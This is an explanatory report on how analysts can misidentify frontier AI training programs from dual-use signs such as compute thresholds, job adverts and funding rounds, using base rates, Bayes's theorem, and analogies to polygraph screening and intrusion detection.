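# False positives and base rates in identifying frontier AI programs from dual-use indicators

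## What counts as a frontier AI program and what counts as a false positive

A frontier AI program is an organized effort, public or secret, to train an AI model at or near the largest scale of its time. Outsiders look for these programs through indicators, which are observable signs such as a job advert, a funding round or a new electrical substation. Most indicators are dual-use, meaning that ordinary commercial activity also produces them. An analyst who relies on them will sooner or later flag (mark for further attention) a company that has no frontier program, which is a false positive. Because the AI industry is very large and frontier programs are few, false positives can easily outnumber correct flags.

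Suppose a software company hires forty machine-learning engineers, raises $300 million and buys the rights to a large collection of text. An analyst must decide whether it is training a frontier model. Any company attempting that needs engineers, money and text, but so does a company building a search engine, or one that trains a freely available model a little further on contracts and court filings and sells the result to law firms.

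### Who asks, and what they are looking for

Intelligence services try to identify frontier AI programs because they want to know what rival states and their companies are building. Export-control officials usually start with the chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. An official who finds such a shipment still has to work out whether the buyer means to train a very large model or do something more ordinary.

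Cloud providers face the question about their own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a frontier training run may well take place on someone else's machines. The designers of treaty verification probably face the hardest version, because they must plan for states determined to hide their programs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task in two. Inspectors would check that the declared uses of large-scale compute (computing power, here thousands of AI chips running for several months) follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centers or in hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips.

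The detection problem lies almost entirely with undeclared uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. These companies are already known to train frontier models, so there is no need to infer it from job adverts, and counting them as successes makes a detection method look better than it is.

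An undeclared program is not necessarily illicit. A company may keep a model in-house for commercial reasons, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that models a company never releases may still fall under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A regulator can therefore know about a program that an analyst in another country cannot see.

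### Where the line runs

"The largest scale of its time" is usually measured by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, requiring companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and California adopted the same threshold in a law of September 2025.

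Compute thresholds are attractive mostly because they are convenient. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the size of a training run as sometimes a proxy for risk, and they use it because the field does not yet understand safety well enough to write rules about it directly. The European Commission's procedure includes a way to clear false positives. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider whose model has passed 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no such risk.

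The EU has not yet changed its threshold. The Commission can do so without a new act of parliament, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year, based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Parliament and the Council amended the Act in May, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In September the published text still set the threshold at 10^25.

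Today's largest training runs are far above both the European and American thresholds. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is Grok 4 at about 5×10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold and five times the American one. Runs in 2026 have probably been larger. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of around 10^27 FLOP for that model. A commenter under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* reached a similar figure from the hardware. About 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together draw some 300 megawatts, can perform roughly 4×10^20 low-precision operations a second, so three months at 40% utilization comes to 1.3×10^27. If these outsiders' estimates are right, the European threshold is about one percent of a current frontier run.

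Any fixed compute threshold stops singling out frontier models as training runs grow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, so a run that led the field two years ago is now about one twenty-fifth the size of the leader. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, at an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was just below the largest models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models above that threshold and 22 more that it could not confidently rule out. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects about thirty by the start of 2027.

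Those 33 models come from fewer than 33 programs, since OpenAI and Google account for fourteen of them. Not all of them are frontier models, either. The Saudi oil company Aramco trained one with an estimated 1.1×10^25 FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute used for xAI's Grok-3, the largest run on the list. Flagging Aramco as a frontier program in mid-2025 would have been a false positive, even though its model exceeded the European threshold. A threshold that rises as training runs grow is better for finding frontier programs. Epoch AI, for example, calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute at its release. But applying this definition requires knowing roughly how much compute everyone else has used.

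Training compute is poorly known, even for models whose existence is public. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. When developers disclose too little, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9×10^24 FLOP and the estimate was 1.5×10^25, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

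Whether a flag is a false positive depends on the compute threshold, so an analyst has to set the threshold before counting errors. Willison (2025) reports that after Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, published a piece on new models, Anthropic told him that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". Epoch AI puts that model at 3.4×10^25 FLOP. Flagging it as above 10^26 would therefore have been a false positive, but flagging it as above 10^25 would have been correct.

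Scale is also an imperfect stand-in for capability, which is what most people care about. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. A definition based on scale will miss a program that gets excellent results from a modest training run. It is still the workable definition for an outside observer, because large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, which are easier to detect than clever algorithms.

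Heavy use of compute is not enough to make a program a frontier AI program. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute is probably used outside frontier labs. A company can fill a very large data center with chips used only to run models for customers, and never train anything near the frontier.

### The four outcomes of a flag

Once the analyst has defined the target, each judgement has four possible outcomes. Flagging an organization is a true positive if it runs a frontier program and a false positive if it does not. Passing over an organization is a false negative if it runs a frontier program and a true negative if it does not. The table shows these outcomes for 1,000 organizations. All of its numbers are illustrative.

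| | Runs a frontier program | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst flags it | 8 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 107 |
| Analyst does not flag it | 2 (false negatives) | 891 (true negatives) | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Five terms describe what is going on in the table:

- The **base rate** is the share of the whole population that really is what the analyst is looking for: 10 in 1,000, or 1%. It depends on the reference class, the population within which one counts.
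- **Sensitivity** is the share of real frontier programs that the indicator flags: 8 in 10, or 80%.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of ordinary organizations that the indicator wrongly flags: 99 in 990, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: 8 in 107, or about 7.5%.
- The **likelihood ratio** is how many times more often the indicator appears among frontier programs than among other organizations: 80% divided by 10%, or 8.

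The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary organizations that the analyst flags, not the share of flags that are wrong. In this example, the analyst flags 99 of the 990 ordinary organizations, a false-positive rate of 10%, but those 99 make up more than 92% of the 107 flags. Accuracy is no better as a guide. This analyst judges 899 of the 1,000 organizations correctly, but someone who never flagged any would judge 990 correctly and find no programs.

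Analysts can only measure sensitivity on programs they already know about, and nearly all of those are announced. Companies that want to attract staff and investors advertise their ambitions, while secret programs have strong reasons to hide the same signs. If sensitivity is 80% among announced programs, it may therefore be much lower among secret ones.

### From the sign to the program

Bayes's theorem connects these quantities. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A base rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Write F for "this organization runs a frontier program", N for "it does not", and E for the indicator. The probability of F once the analyst has seen E is

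P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / P(E),

and the same formula with N in place of F gives P(N | E). Dividing one by the other removes P(E), which is the same in both, and leaves

P(F | E) / P(N | E) = [P(F) / P(N)] × [P(E | F) / P(E | N)],

or in words:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.**

The prior odds are the odds before the analyst sees the indicator, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. With the illustrative numbers, multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99 by 8 gives posterior odds of 8 to 99, which is 8 chances in 107, the same 7.5% as in the table.

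A missing indicator is also evidence. Frontier programs lack this indicator 20% of the time and other organizations lack it 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for its absence is about 0.22. Its absence lowers the odds that an organization is a frontier program to 2 to 891, and the probability from 1% to about 0.2%.

The odds form is useful because it separates the quality of the indicator from the rarity of the target. Two analysts can agree that an indicator has a likelihood ratio of 8 and still reach very different conclusions because they started from different base rates. The odds form also shows that a flag with 7.5% precision can be useful. The 107 flagged organizations include 8 of the 10 real programs, and looking closely at 107 organizations is much easier than looking closely at 1,000. But the flag does not justify treating any one of the 107 as a probable frontier program.

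People get this wrong in a predictable way. In 1982 the physician David Eddy described asking doctors a question with similar figures. In his example, 1% of patients have a cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. About 95 in 100 of the doctors put the chance of cancer after a positive test at around 75%, when it is about 7.5%. They had apparently mistaken the probability of a positive test given cancer for the probability of cancer given a positive test, an error known as the confusion of the inverse.

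It is a mistake to infer from "frontier programs show this sign" that "organizations that show this sign are frontier programs". Every frontier program hires machine-learning engineers, raises or spends a great deal of money and acquires text. Knowing this does not by itself help an analyst judge whether a software company that does the same is a frontier program, because the likelihood ratio also depends on how often ordinary companies do these things. If every other AI company did them too, the ratio would be 1, and the posterior odds would equal the prior odds.

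## Why most flags are wrong when the target is rare

Across the whole AI industry, frontier programs are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 10,000 AI companies run frontier programs, and that an indicator has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. An analyst who checks every company will correctly flag 18 of the 20 programs, but will also flag 10% of the other 9,980 companies, or 998. Only 18 of the 1,016 flags are correct, a precision of 1.8%.

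Bayes's theorem gives the same answer. The prior odds are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499, and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the posterior odds are 9 to 499. A flagged company would have an even chance of running a frontier program only if the likelihood ratio were 499. If sensitivity stayed at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.18%. The analyst would then flag 18 ordinary companies along with the 18 that run frontier programs.

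Raising sensitivity hardly improves precision. An indicator that caught all 20 programs would raise precision from 1.8% to only 2.0%, because the 998 wrong flags would remain. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% instead would raise precision to 15%. With that false-positive rate, even an indicator that caught only 10 of the 20 programs would reach 9%.

Most of the correct flags are also useless to someone looking for undeclared programs. If 18 of the 20 programs are public knowledge, about 16 of the 18 correct flags will point to those. Excluding the 18 known programs leaves 9,982 companies, two of which have undeclared programs. Among these, the same indicator produces 1.8 correct flags on average and 998 wrong ones. Precision is below 0.2%, or about one correct flag in 555. For a flag to have even odds of being correct, the indicator would need a likelihood ratio of 4,990.

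### How many companies and how many programs

Ten thousand companies is about the right order of magnitude. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 3,499 AI companies worldwide were newly funded in 2025, 71% more than in 2024. Its figures for the 15 leading countries add up to about 16,000 newly funded companies since 2013, some of which must have closed or merged.

The companies in that count are a convenient list to screen, but the list has gaps. It covers only companies with more than $1.5 million in funding, and it leaves out money from Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Screening can't flag an organization that is missing from the list, and an oil company like Aramco would probably not appear on a list of AI start-ups.

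The number of frontier programs depends on the definition used. Epoch AI's group of leading developers has five members, but a tally of its list shows that the 33 models it had placed above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 came from 12 developers. Only two of those models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise expects the law, which combines the 10^26 threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, to apply to "only a handful of actors".

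Wider definitions give larger numbers. At least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These describe how a developer plans to test its models and limit their risks as they become more capable, so having one is a rough sign of frontier ambitions. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, many of them probably far from the frontier. Twenty is therefore a reasonable middle figure for a worked example, though five or fifty would also be defensible.

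### Lie detectors and intrusion alarms

Governments ran into the same problem when they used lie detectors to look for spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee calculated what would happen if a US agency tested a hypothetical 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. The committee assumed a test more accurate than the research on polygraphs supported.

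If examiners set the test to catch about 80% of spies, 1,606 people fail it: 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees. With a stricter threshold, only 41 people fail, of whom 39 are loyal, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Precision, the percentage of people flagged who are actually spies, rises from 0.5% to about 5%. The stricter test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, which is still less than the 99.9% that would be correct if everyone passed.

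The stricter threshold raises the likelihood ratio of a failed test from about 5 to about 51, but even odds would require a ratio of 999. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. If agencies used it anyway, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

A second example, from computer security, has a much lower base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries, so one entry in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless entry in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are correct. Catching only 70% of intrusions lowers that share to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000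 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

Axelsson then compared these requirements with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Some detectors that looked for signatures of known attacks came close to the required performance, but in the largest evaluation their detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack. An analyst whose picture of a frontier program is based on OpenAI and xAI may likewise miss one organized differently.

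Operators also stop trusting alarms that are often false. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most do so well before half of the warnings are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to a signal instead of acting on every one.

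Waiting may suit AI analysts too, since large training runs last for months. But these analysts get less feedback than a network's security officer, who sees attempted intrusions every day and can learn from them which alarms to trust. Someone looking for undeclared frontier programs may go years without finding out whether a particular flag was right.

### Choosing the reference class

The polygraph committee also applied its hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83% and 98% of the suspects who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold, compared with 0.5% to 5% of the government employees who fail. The test is equally accurate in both groups, and only the share of guilty people differs. The National Research Council found that the base rate affected the number of false positives per correct detection far more than the test's accuracy or threshold did.

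An analyst can also search a population in which frontier programs are more common. Training a frontier model normally takes a very large computing site. Suppose the world has 500 such sites, each belonging to a different company, and each of the 20 programs uses one. These numbers are illustrative, although Epoch AI's database of large computing clusters has more than 500 entries. The same indicator now produces 18 correct flags and 48 wrong ones, so precision is 27%. The likelihood ratio needed for even odds has fallen from 499 to 24.

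The analyst has first used another piece of evidence, that the company has a large site, and the indicator itself is no better than before. All 20 frontier programs have a large site, compared with 480 of the 9,980 other companies (4.8%). Having one therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 21, which raises the prior odds from 1:499 to 1:24.

An analyst who has used size to choose the reference class cannot use it again as evidence. Suppose the analyst starts with the 500 large sites, applies the original indicator, and then counts large size as further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21. The analyst will conclude that a flagged site has an 89% chance of being a frontier program, when the correct figure is still 27%. Every site in the class is large, so the likelihood ratio for being large is 1 within it. Differences in size among the 500 may still be informative, for example if frontier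 programs tend to occupy the ten largest sites. But the analyst has to measure the likelihood ratio for those differences among large sites, not among AI companies in general.

The example assumes that the original indicator's false-positive rate remains 10% among companies with large computing sites. That is optimistic, because these companies resemble frontier developers in other ways as well. Suppose the indicator is a burst of hiring machine-learning engineers, and 40% of the ordinary companies with large sites show it. The analyst would then wrongly flag 192 sites instead of 48, and precision would be less than 9%.

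Narrowing the class can also exclude the target. If both undeclared programs spread their training across many small sites, an analyst who examines only large sites will find neither, however good the indicator. If both use large sites, the analyst can expect 1.8 correct flags and 48 wrong ones, a precision of 3.6%. That is about twenty times the precision of screening every company, but the analyst still gets roughly 27 wrong flags for each correct one.

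No single reference class is uniquely correct, but a sensible rule is to use the narrowest one for which the analyst can still reasonably estimate how many members there are and how many of them are frontier programs. "Large sites" probably passes this test. "Large sites run by secretive companies with military ties" may well have a higher base rate, but that rate is unknown.

### Why the base rate is hard to know

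There are few confirmed cases, and developers now disclose less about them. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training data size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, only nine have estimates that it calls high-precision, and ten have speculative estimates.

An indicator's sensitivity is also uncertain because there are so few known developers. Suppose, for illustration, that 11 of the 12 known developers show an indicator. The best estimate of its sensitivity is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to almost 100%. That interval accounts only for chance, not for any difference between announced and undeclared programs.

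Undeclared programs are missing from the data almost by definition. To compile its list, Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading developers, the top scores on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This search would miss a model that its developer never released, submitted to a benchmark or uploaded. Epoch AI judges in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the largest models of any given time are probably public, while smaller ones may not be. This seems plausible for companies that sell access to their models, but a list of public models cannot confirm it.

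The numbers also change quickly. The OECD's count of language-model developers was 9 in January 2024, so it grew fivefold in a little over two years. Epoch AI projects about thirty models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and its central projection for 2030 is more than 200. These are models, not programs, but the number of developers above that threshold will presumably rise too. An analyst who uses a fixed compute threshold therefore needs a new base rate at least every year.

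Counts based on a moving threshold are steadier. Epoch AI also tracked how many notable models each year used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The historical median is 3, and the central projection for 2030 is 11, though more extreme scenarios range from 3 to 56.

Because the base rate is so uncertain, repeating the calculation for a range of base rates is better than arguing about a single one. The table does this for the same indicator, with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. All of its numbers are illustrative.

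| Frontier programs | Correct flags | Wrong flags among 10,000 companies | Precision among companies | Wrong flags among 500 large sites | Precision among large sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 999.5 | 0.4% | 49.5 | 8% |
| 20 | 18 | 998 | 1.8% | 48 | 27% |
| 50 | 45 | 995 | 4.3% | 45 | 50% |

For someone screening all AI companies, the exact base rate hardly matters. A tenfold increase in the number of programs raises precision about tenfold, but more than 95% of flags are wrong in every row. The same uncertainty matters much more among large sites, where a flag is a weak lead if there are five programs but is as likely as not to be correct if there are fifty. An analyst therefore gains more from counting programs carefully when the reference class is better.

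### States with a reason to hide

A base rate taken from announced companies may not apply to a government that wants to hide its program. Counting start-ups, for example, cannot measure how likely a state is to cheat on a treaty limiting AI training.

This objection is right about the state as a whole. A government's aims, resources and past conduct are a better starting point than the number of AI companies in the world, and an analyst might reasonably use them to put the chance of a hidden program at 10% or 50%. But the analyst still has to find the program. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a country has exactly one hidden program, and that it is equally likely to be at any of 200 sites. The chance that a particular site houses it is then 0.25% before the analyst looks at any indicator. If the usual indicator, with its likelihood ratio of 9, appears there, the chance rises to 2.2%. These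 numbers are also illustrative, but they show that an analyst can have good reason to strongly suspect a government without having good reason to strongly suspect each site.

Analysts may also be able to put limits on an unknown base rate. The National Research Council acknowledged that nobody knows how many spies any agency has, but noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. It argued that the base rate for the most serious threats would be very low even if their true number were ten times the number of reported cases. Applying the same tenfold margin to the 10,000-company example would mean 20 undeclared programs instead of two. Precision would be 1.8%, so nearly every flag would still be wrong.

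The argument is weaker for AI than for espionage. The Council could draw on decades of spy cases, but there is no comparable public record of hidden frontier programs later uncovered. A tenfold margin is therefore a guess. It is still somewhat reassuring, because only a much larger error would overturn the conclusion. For a flag to be as likely right as wrong, about 1,000 of the 10,000 companies would need to have hidden programs, far more than anyone has suggested.

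A state that wants to hide a frontier AI program can reduce the indicator's sensitivity. The National Research Council warned that countermeasures could seriously weaken polygraph screening, especially when the people using them had strong incentives and ample resources. A government hiding an AI program would fit that description. If concealment reduced the indicator's sensitivity from 90% to 10%, the same as its false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and neither finding the indicator nor failing to find it would carry any information. At 90% sensitivity, failing to find it would divide the odds of a frontier program by nine.

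## What hiring, funding and data purchases can and cannot show

Outsiders can follow hiring, funding and some data purchases from public sources. The more common these signs are among ordinary companies, the less an analyst can learn from them. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so an indicator's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by its false-positive rate. If 5% of ordinary companies show a sign, the ratio is at most 20; if half do, it is at most 2. An analyst can calculate this limit without knowing anything about secret programs.

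### Hiring

Nearly 5% of job adverts on Indeed mentioned AI at the end of February 2026, according to the site's research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), which had put the figure at 4.2% two months earlier. In Britain the share rose from about 2% in 2023 to 9.4% by late June 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges*.

Stricter definitions give lower figures. The labor-market data company Lightcast counts an advert only if it lists at least one AI-related skill, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*. In 2025, such adverts made up 2.6% of the total in the United States, 1.9% in Britain and 4.7% in Singapore, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Even this definition includes jobs in AI ethics and governance. Indeed Hiring Lab also found that roughly a quarter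 of adverts mentioning AI gave little idea of how the worker would use it.

Analysts flag companies rather than individual adverts, so the share of companies with at least one AI job advert is more useful. Indeed Hiring Lab put it at 5.7% of US firms in November 2025. Even if every frontier AI developer posts such adverts, their likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 17.5 among US firms. The maximum was about 50 in 2018, when only about 2% of firms had one.

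The ceiling on the likelihood ratio is much lower among large employers. In 2025, 11.1% of the largest third of firms and 49.9% of the largest 1% had an AI advert, with size measured by the number of adverts posted (Indeed Hiring Lab). The ratio can therefore be no higher than 9 in the first group and 2 in the second. Among AI companies, an advert is almost worthless as evidence, because presumably nearly all of them advertise for AI staff at some point. If, for illustration, 80% did, the ceiling would be 1.25.

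The share of a company's job adverts that mention AI does little to identify frontier programs, because by late 2025 it averaged more than 40% among US firms with at least one such advert. Searching job titles for "AI" is stricter. Gusto's *The Rise of AI Jobs at Small Businesses?* (2025), which uses the payroll company's own records, found the term in the titles of only 0.95% of the people small technology firms hired that year. But most of the firms that made these hires were building ordinary AI products, and others were probably consultancies helping clients use AI.

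Frontier developers' job adverts are less distinctive than one might expect. Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the roles open in early March 2026 at leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Sales and related jobs had become the largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
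|---|---|---|
| Sales and related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design made up 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them in research. Those 50 are not many more than the 40 machine-learning engineers that the software company in the opening example hired. As frontier developers hire more salespeople and customer engineers, their careers pages look more like those of any business software company. An analyst who looked for a high share of research jobs would probably flag small research start-ups and miss OpenAI.

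A lack of sales hiring does not rule out a frontier AI program either. Denain and Hutcheson found that Google DeepMind's job adverts contained little about sales, because Google's existing sales staff sell its models. A secret government program would have no customers, so it would not need sales staff.

The job adverts in Denain and Hutcheson's study do not show how many people a developer hired or how large its team is. One listing may lead to ten hires or none, and twenty listings may belong to a large team or to one that does not exist yet. More importantly, the study covers only leading developers, so its figures cannot be used to estimate the false-positive rate.

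Hiring for some jobs should be a better sign of a frontier AI program than hiring for "machine-learning engineer", a title that also covers people who improve shopping recommendations or detect card fraud. A frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips working together for months, so it needs engineers who can divide a model among those chips, keep the network between them fast and restart the run when hardware fails. Few companies need people who have done this at such a scale.

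Frontier developers also recruit people to obtain data centers. Anthropic was advertising for a mechanical engineer to direct outside firms' cooling designs, someone to manage construction partners, and three lawyers to negotiate data-center contracts. Data-center builders and cloud companies hire such people too, so these jobs are stronger evidence of a frontier AI program at a company that does not sell computing capacity.

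A narrow search can easily miss frontier programs. An analyst who treated job openings in chip design as the sign of a frontier program would find OpenAI, which had 21, but miss Anthropic, which had none. The same search would also flag companies whose whole business is designing chips.

Suppose that 70% of frontier programs and 3% of other AI companies advertise jobs tied to very large training clusters, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 23. An analyst could check the 3% by reading the job adverts of a random sample of AI companies, but showing that an indicator has a very low false-positive rate takes a large sample. If none of 200 ordinary companies matches the indicator, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (with 95% confidence). In the earlier example of 10,000 companies and 20 frontier programs, an indicator needed a likelihood ratio of 499 to give even odds that a matching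 company was a frontier program. To establish that ratio with the same confidence for an indicator with 90% sensitivity, the analyst would have to check about 1,660 ordinary companies without finding a single match.

Adverts also miss some hiring. The recruitment-software company Ashby reports that employers hire through agencies more often for technical jobs with "AI" in the title than for other technical jobs, and less often through direct applications and referrals. The people running a secret program could hire only through agencies or advertise under a parent company's name.

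### A public dataset for comparison

Until recently, analysts could compare companies using a well-documented public dataset. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) compiled figures on AI research, patents and staff at hundreds of companies, including the whole S&P 500 index of large American firms. The dataset's documentation, ETO's *Private-Sector AI Indicators*, explains their methods.

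ETO's staff matched each company by hand to its entries in other databases, such as LinkedIn and Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding. Where a source had no company identifiers, they searched for the company's known names. They assigned research papers by authors' stated affiliations, so a paper with authors at Microsoft and Pfizer counted once for each company. They identified AI patents from keywords and patent-office classifications. For many companies, they added subsidiaries' figures to the parent's.

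The staff figures came from public LinkedIn profiles, which the data company Revelio Labs sorts into 1,000 roles. ETO counted people as "AI workers" if they had a role in data science or technical research, plus a relevant degree where the job required one. The category does not distinguish people who train frontier models from people who forecast supermarket sales.

ETO disclosed the sources of error in its data. It chose companies according to its own research priorities and users' requests, so they do not represent the whole industry. Its staff figures relied on LinkedIn, where members describe their own jobs, sometimes inaccurately, and which China and Russia block. ETO therefore advised "extreme caution" with staff figures for companies outside the United States. Patent offices can take years to release filings, so the figures for recent patent growth usually described a period three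 to six years earlier. They would have included little or nothing from a laboratory founded in 2023.

The ETO dataset contains no measure of computing capacity. It is probably most useful for estimating false-positive rates among large American firms. An analyst could set a threshold for the number of AI workers, count the S&P 500 companies above it and check how many of those train frontier models. The result would be out of date, however, because ETO last updated the staff figures in late 2024 and the dataset as a whole in October 2025, and archived it on 11 May 2026.

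### Funding

Very large funding rounds are much rarer than AI job adverts, so they are better at distinguishing frontier AI programs from others. Using Crunchbase's figures, International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that 14 companies worldwide raised rounds of $1 billion or more in the first quarter of 2026, 16 in the second and a record 27 in the third. AI start-ups raised $102 billion of the $159 billion invested in all start-ups in the third quarter.

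Most companies that raise a billion dollars are not training frontier models. Crunchbase classed seven of the 16 that did so in the second quarter as "frontier labs", according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). That label is loose enough to include Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Anthropic, which raised $65 billion that quarter, clearly trains at the largest scale, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun may come close enough to count. Frontier programs therefore received 25% of the billion-dollar rounds if all four count, and 6% if only Anthropic does.

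In other quarters, many of the largest venture rounds also went to companies that do not develop general-purpose models. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), a Chinese survey of American venture capital, names six of the largest recipients in the third quarter of 2026. Two, Safe Superintelligence and Mistral, develop general-purpose models. The others are Databricks (data software), Crusoe (data centers), Cognition (a coding assistant) and the Boring Company (tunnels). SiliconANGLE (2025) lists nine billion-dollar rounds from the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic, xAI and Mistral raised three of them, and the rest went to companies working on chips, data centers, robots, databases and quantum computers.

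Raising the threshold removes many of these false positives, but it leaves mainly well-known companies that analysts could identify without funding data. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and the self-driving-car company Waymo $16 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A threshold of $20 billion would exclude Waymo and keep OpenAI and Anthropic.

Lowering the threshold to $100 million brings in far more companies. SiliconANGLE reports that 91 companies raised at least that much in relatively early rounds (Series A and B) in the second quarter of 2026. Early in the year, more than 40% of the money in seed and Series A rounds went into rounds of $100 million or more, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's examples include the AI laboratory Humans&, which raised $480 million, and the brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs, which raised $252 million.

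Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 AI companies raise at least a billion dollars in a year, and that ten of those 50 run frontier programs. The sensitivity is 50%, because ten of the 20 companies with frontier programs raise that much, and the precision is 20%, because ten of the 50 companies that raise that much have frontier programs. The false-positive rate is 40 in 9,980, or 0.4%, so the likelihood ratio is about 125. If 400 companies raise at least $100 million, including 12 with frontier programs, the likelihood ratio is only about 15.

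The amount a company raises cannot show how it will use the money. A frontier developer may spend a billion dollars on computing for a training run, while an application company may spend the same amount running other developers' models for its customers. A cloud company may buy the same chips to rent out. Huxiu's survey reports that cloud providers use investments to secure long-term contracts for their own services, so a funding round that comes with a large computing contract may still be for ordinary use. A commitment to buy computing for training would be stronger evidence, but companies seldom disclose their spending in such detail.

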